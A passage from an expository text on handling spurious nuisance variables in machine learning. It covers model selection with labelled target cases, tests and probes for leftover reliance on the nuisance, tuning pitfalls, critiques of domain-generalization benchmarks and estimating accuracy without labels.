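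These rates are for squared loss. For accuracy in the running example, if the gap between following N and using C is five points, it takes about 530 labelled cases for a 95% interval for the gap to exclude zero. It takes only about five cases if N's agreement with Y has fallen to 20%.

In simulations of the disease example, eight labelled cases were enough for the procedure to do well at most shift sizes. With four, it did worse than the best stable predictor at medium shifts, and longer lists widened the gap. When the shift was large, it chose a good predictor even when the list contained all 16 subsets.

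The list of stable subsets also keeps information that invariant causal prediction discards. If the training environments differ only in one of the two causes, every stable subset contains that cause, and it is the only variable they all share. If we predict from that cause alone, the error grows without limit as the other cause shifts. The best subset is still on the list, and we can use the labelled cases to find it.

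Kostin and colleagues present two experiments on real systems as support for the theory. The first used sensor readings from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a light source and polarising filters. They trained on three environments, kept the subsets of variables that passed a test of invariance, and measured error under a new, strong intervention as the number of labelled cases grew. The second predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. No subset of the nine passed the invariance test, probably because many influences on the genes were unobserved, so the researchers used all 512 subsets. This experiment therefore tests their selection procedure, not the value of causal knowledge.

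### Which method suits which situation

The builders can't use any of these methods if they will have no data from the new environment, or if the model must make predictions one at a time as cases arrive. They must then choose in advance between discarding N and reducing its weight, for instance with anchor regression.

When a batch of unlabelled inputs is available, selecting variables by environment is better than discarding N if the core features leave much of Y unexplained, N failed in some training environments, and that failure is recognisable from the inputs. If the builders can't rule out two changes that look alike in the inputs but require opposite choices about N, they need labels.

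Relearning N makes sense when the builders already have a stable, well-calibrated model and think C and N are conditionally independent given Y. It doesn't require N to have failed in training, and it can use a correlation that has reversed. In the running example, it improves accuracy only when N agrees with Y more than 75% or less than 25% of the time, although it sharpens the probabilities whenever agreement isn't exactly 50%.

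Labelled target cases are worth collecting when the candidates would perform very differently. They are also the only direct way to check the assumptions behind the other methods. Once there are enough of them to fit an accurate model from scratch, the old candidates are no longer needed.

All these methods let N influence the prediction, so they are unsuitable when N is a protected attribute and the builders want the model to ignore it even where it predicts well.

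## Testing whether accuracy survived the removal

A removal can fail because the model still uses N or because it has lost some of C along with N. No single number is enough to detect both failures, as four models for the running example show. The first follows N, the second uses C alone, the third outputs N × S, where S is the unrelated coin toss from earlier, and the fourth always predicts +1.

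| Test | Follows N | Uses C alone | Outputs N × S | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, N agrees with Y 80% (training) | 80% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy, N agrees with Y 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy, N agrees with Y 20% | 20% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions that change when N is flipped | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only flipping N shows that the model that outputs N × S depends on N. The constant model passes that test but is useless.

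### The tests in order

Overall accuracy is among the tests that need the least data, since it requires only an ordinary test set of cases from the training distribution that weren't used in training or tuning. Scoring the models with and without N on the same cases measures how much accuracy drops when N is removed. A small drop isn't evidence that the removal worked, because a removal that did nothing would cause no drop. A large drop may mean that N was informative or that the method damaged C. A reference model that never had access to N can separate these explanations, as the network trained on grey images did for Colored MNIST.

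The next check is worst-group accuracy, which requires test cases with N recorded. The smallest group often has few of them. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of CelebA in which the worst group is blond men, with 180 test photographs. If a model gets 60% of those right, the 95% interval extends about seven points either way. Taking the lowest of several noisy figures also makes a model look worse than it is. With four groups of 100 cases and a true accuracy of 75% in each, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 70.5%. The test can't detect reliance on a nuisance variable that nobody recorded.

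The builders can then work out accuracy as the correlation goes from strong to reversed. If Y and N each have two values, and N agrees with Y at the same rate q for both values of Y,

accuracy at q = q · a + (1 − q) · b,

where a is the accuracy among cases in which N and Y agree and b is the accuracy among the rest. With 90% and 10% of the Waterbirds test images on their usual background, the ordinary network of Puli and colleagues scored 91% and 66%, which gives a = 94% and b = 63%. For nuisance-randomised distillation, the same calculation gives 85% and 83%. The two lines cross at q = 0.69, so the removal improves accuracy once fewer than about 69% of birds appear on their usual background.

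This calculation holds everything else fixed, so it will overestimate accuracy if a new hospital has blurrier X-rays as well as a different mix of patients. If N is continuous or has many values, the builders need to resample the test data at several strengths of correlation instead.

Pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance variable test whether it affects individual predictions. The builders should record changes in the predicted probabilities as well as in the final answers, since a shift from 95% to 55% leaves the answer the same. They also need a control, because the editing itself can change predictions. If pasting a cow onto a different pasture changes as many predictions as pasting it onto sand, the pasting is probably causing the changes. Each pair also tests only what was edited, such as the adjectives swapped in reviews.

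The last test uses an environment that the builders kept out of training and tuning, such as another hospital or a later year. It can expose changes that nobody thought to simulate. The builders should use it only once, because if they adjust the model after seeing the result, the environment becomes part of the tuning data. A good score is weak evidence if N kept its old relation to Y there, so they should also report how often N and Y agree in that environment.

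Pretraining can also compromise this test. If a network was pretrained on thousands of sketches, sketches are not really held out. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test environment, and recommends using several test environments. The tests are still necessary at larger scale, since the newer image models that Bersch and colleagues tested still depended on the background.

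### Probing for leftover information

A probe is a small classifier that predicts N from a finished representation R. The builders freeze the model, compute R for new cases where N was recorded, train the probe on some of those cases, and score it on the rest.

The probe's score needs a suitable baseline. In the running example, C and N are independent given Y, yet a probe can predict N correctly 65% of the time from a representation that contains only C. To test conditional independence, the builders must therefore probe separately within each target value. N is +1 in 80% of cases with Y = +1, so a probe that always outputs +1 is 80% accurate on those cases without using R. A probe must exceed that accuracy to show that R contains information about N within this group.

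A failed probe shows only that this type of classifier couldn't detect N. Linear erasure, for instance, stops linear probes but not necessarily nonlinear ones. At least one nonlinear probe is worth trying, with enough cases to train it properly.

But a successful probe doesn't prove that the prediction uses N. Suppose R consists of C and N, and the last layer gives C a weight of 1 and N a weight of 0. A probe would recover N perfectly, but changing N would never change the prediction. Something close to this happens when builders retrain only the last layer, as Kirichenko did. The model relies less on the background, but R hasn't changed, so a probe finds the same information about the background as before.

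To test whether the prediction uses N, the builders can probe the model's output instead of R, again within each target value, or reuse the paired inputs. They can also erase the direction that the probe found and see whether predictions change, though that direction may also carry some of C. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related diagnosis that splits a model's error in new environments into parts. This helps to distinguish a representation that lacks the necessary information from a classifier that misuses a good representation.

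Leftover information about N still matters if other people will use the representation, because training a new last layer on biased data could make the model depend on N again.

### How tuning can undo the removal

Every removal method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps. Developers usually train versions with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. If they choose by average accuracy on data like the training data, they will tend to keep the version that removed the least. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult data, for example, the network with no penalty had the lowest overall error, so choosing this way would have meant using no penalty. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) explains poor results on data with a reversed correlation the same way. The validation set contains the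 old correlation, so models that use it score higher.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes three ways of selecting a model. The choice of method matters a great deal on Colored MNIST when the candidates are a model that follows colour and one that uses shape, because colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

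| Where the builders measure accuracy | Follows colour | Uses shape | They select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused cases from both training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the other | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| The test environment | 10% | 75% | Shape |

Holding out whole environments doesn't help here, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments. It would help if colour agreed with the label only 20% of the time in one of them. Selecting on the test environment works, but uses information the builders wouldn't have in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and limit each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the test environment. They also recommend that anyone proposing a method specify how to choose its settings.

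If N is recorded for the validation cases, the builders can select a model by its average accuracy with every group weighted equally, where the model that follows N scores 50%, or by its worst-group accuracy, where that model scores zero. A few dozen cases are enough to reject such an extreme model, but separating worst-group accuracies of 70% and 75% with 95% confidence takes about 600 cases in that group if the models' mistakes are unrelated. If N agrees with Y 95% of the time, each of the two smallest groups makes up 2.5% of the data, so the builders would have to record N for about 24,000 validation cases. They also need separate data to test the selected version, because its validation score is probably partly due to luck.

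Without records of N, the builders can check whether the representation is independent of the environment among cases with the same target. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that selecting models by this conditional independence worked better than selecting them by validation accuracy. The builders still have to check accuracy, because a representation that carries no information would also pass the independence test.

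### Ordinary training as the standard to beat

Inconsistent tuning made early comparisons between methods hard to interpret. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, which tested nine algorithms with the same procedure on seven image datasets. For each algorithm and test environment, they tried 20 random choices of settings and applied all three selection rules. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the state of the art on every dataset.

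On four of the datasets, networks given ordinary training in DomainBed beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Some of that gain probably came from larger networks, since DomainBed used a 50-layer network for photographs where much of the earlier work had used 18 layers. But every algorithm in DomainBed used the same networks. Five years later, Yu and colleagues still described no method as substantially better than ordinary training.

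But the comparison provides little evidence about nuisances whose correlation reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment clearly changes how images relate to labels. In the others, new environments mostly bring new kinds of images, such as sketches instead of photographs. *OoD Bench* (2022) later named these two kinds of change correlation shift and diversity shift. There is no particular reason to expect a method designed for correlation shift to help with diversity shift.

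### Causal features in tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, asked whether restricting a model to causes of the target makes it more accurate in new environments. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they consulted existing research and grouped the features by their causal relation to the target. For diabetes, for instance, they classed education and former smoking as causal, high blood pressure as an effect, and obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

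In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in both the training environments and new ones. Models with the larger set of arguably causal features came second, and those with the strictly causal set came last. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. In all five tasks that had effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments.

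Methods that look for stable features did no better. IRM and four related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where the researchers could run them. Invariant causal prediction returned no features in five of six tasks. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy in the training environments, which favours weak penalties, so the IRM results are less convincing than the comparison of feature sets.

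The strictly causal sets were also very small, with 4 of the 23 features for income and 5 of the 7,491 for hospital mortality. Leaving out so much information lowers accuracy if some of the discarded features are proxies for unrecorded causes, as in Zuo and Wang's example. To check whether their classification of the features explained the result, Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a real cause.

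Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, so they don't think their results contradict it. They suggest that one reason using all the features works is that, if environments are reweighted versions of one another, the best predictor in one is the best in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail badly when they also depend on the target. Lowering the agreement between N and Y from 80% to 20% in the running example also reweights the cases, and it reverses the best prediction.

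Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features classified as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Either the classification was wrong or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the target. Either way, the causal models had discarded stable features and kept unstable ones.

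They also simulated data in which the causal features should win:

Y = ax + s · (effect of the other features) + noise.

The models were trained with s = 1. The model with all the features was more accurate when s stayed at 1 in the test, and the causal model was more accurate when s changed to −1. A smaller change would have been enough to favor the causal model. If x and the other features are independent with mean zero, and v is the variance of the other features' effect at s = 1, the causal model's squared error exceeds the noise by s²v and the full model's by (1 − s)²v. The causal model is therefore more accurate whenever s is below one half.

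So the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Labeling a feature as causal or non-causal is a poor substitute for checking whether its relation to the target has changed.

### Whether the benchmarks punish the nuisance

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate in new environments. Some researchers take this pattern, called accuracy on the line, as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern shows a fault in the benchmarks, because their test environments don't contain a shift that would make a model that uses the nuisance less accurate.

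The running example shows what such a shift requires. Suppose several models use C but switch to following N in a random share t of cases. Their accuracies, in percent, are

training: 75 + 5t

test: 75 + (100q − 75)t.

If q falls from 0.80 in training to 0.78 in the test, the models that use N more are still more accurate in both. If q falls to 0.20, they lose 11 points in the test for every point they gain in training. The break-even value is again 0.75, so using N can still improve accuracy on a benchmark that weakens the correlation.

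Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), which describes the work, calls a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well in the test environment. The researchers audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, and found that most were misspecified. To build better benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations.

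This criterion depends on the models as well as the data. Models that all ignore N and differ only in how well they detect C would show accuracy on the line even at q = 0.20, so the audit is informative only if some of the models use N. Ordinary training usually ensures this. Choosing benchmarks by this criterion also means choosing cases where ordinary training does badly. These benchmarks are right for testing whether a method resists a harmful nuisance, but they don't show how often harmful nuisances occur.

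*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data more often than the averages imply. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the usual test data for large subsets on which the better models did worse. For chest X-rays, they trained models on images from four sources and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the four sources and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 across all the test images, but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them.

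| Test data | Cases | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

A long enough search can find a subset with an odd pattern, so the researchers measured the correlations on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. The selected wildlife photographs tended to be infrared or show partly hidden animals, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data. Among the X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with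 conditions of the lining of the lungs.

The negative correlations could have a cause other than a nuisance. If the fifth hospital labelled some conditions differently, models that had learned the training labels more accurately would also do worse on those patients. To tell which explanation is right, the builders would have to inspect the subset or edit the suspected nuisance in its images.

### Benchmarks that disagree

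Even benchmarks designed around a known nuisance can produce conflicting rankings of methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

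They propose that a useful benchmark should pass three tests. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one model normally and one with reweighting, and compute

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)].

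K is high when discouraging use of the nuisance helps a lot in the worst group. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++. This would explain the conflict, since NICO++ is hard for reasons mostly unrelated to a spurious correlation.

ImageNetBG, a benchmark built from Xiao and colleagues' photographs, failed all three tests. Its groups differed so little under ordinary training that it had no real worst group. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, failed the agreement test. That result is less certain, because most of the other benchmarks contain images, and Bell and colleagues say K values aren't comparable between image and language models.

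One suggestion for a new dataset is to compute K and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In a trial on eight datasets, this choice matched or beat the alternatives on five. But compared with the usual practice of using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, it raised worst-group accuracy by only about a third of a point on average. Reweighting, resampling and group DRO did consistently well across benchmarks, which is a safer finding. All of these results relied on selecting models by worst-group validation accuracy, so they apply to model builders who have group labels.

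### Estimating accuracy without labels

Builders who lack labels from a new environment can't rely on the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy there. In the running example, a model trained on both bits is 80% accurate in training, and its average confidence is also 80%. If N's agreement with Y falls to 20%, the model's average confidence falls only to 69%, while its accuracy falls to 20%.

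Yu and colleagues tested ten methods for predicting accuracy without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy and computed the correlation between the rankings. On CIFAR-10-C, which consists of small photographs with artificial corruptions, nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, they tested only on the worst group. At most one method per dataset exceeded 0.7, and the average correlations were 0.06, 0.04 and −0.25, respectively. They attribute this to overconfidence. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can misclassify a blond man as not blond with high confidence.

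Part of the failure has a simpler cause, which is that each of these worst groups contains a single target value, such as waterbirds on land. Two of the methods compare the mix of predicted labels with the mix in the validation data. A perfect model labels every bird in the group a waterbird, and these methods count the difference from the validation mix as a serious error, so better models get worse scores. On Waterbirds, the two methods' correlations were −0.96 and −0.88.

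As a check, Yu and colleagues took five methods that don't need a variety of labels and applied them to one category of PACS at a time. The methods' average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across categories, compared with 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. A strong spurious correlation is the most likely explanation for the failure, since having one target value doesn't explain it alone. But PACS differs from the other datasets in other ways too, and each of those three has only 30 models, so a single correlation near zero is uncertain by about 0.35 either way.

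On PACS, three of the four most reliable methods were better at ranking models that started from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions, than models that started from a network pretrained on labelled images. Yu and colleagues suggest that CLIP-based models are less overconfident. Most methods did worse on the larger of the two architectures tested. Both comparisons used only PACS, so they don't show whether better pretraining would help on Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert.
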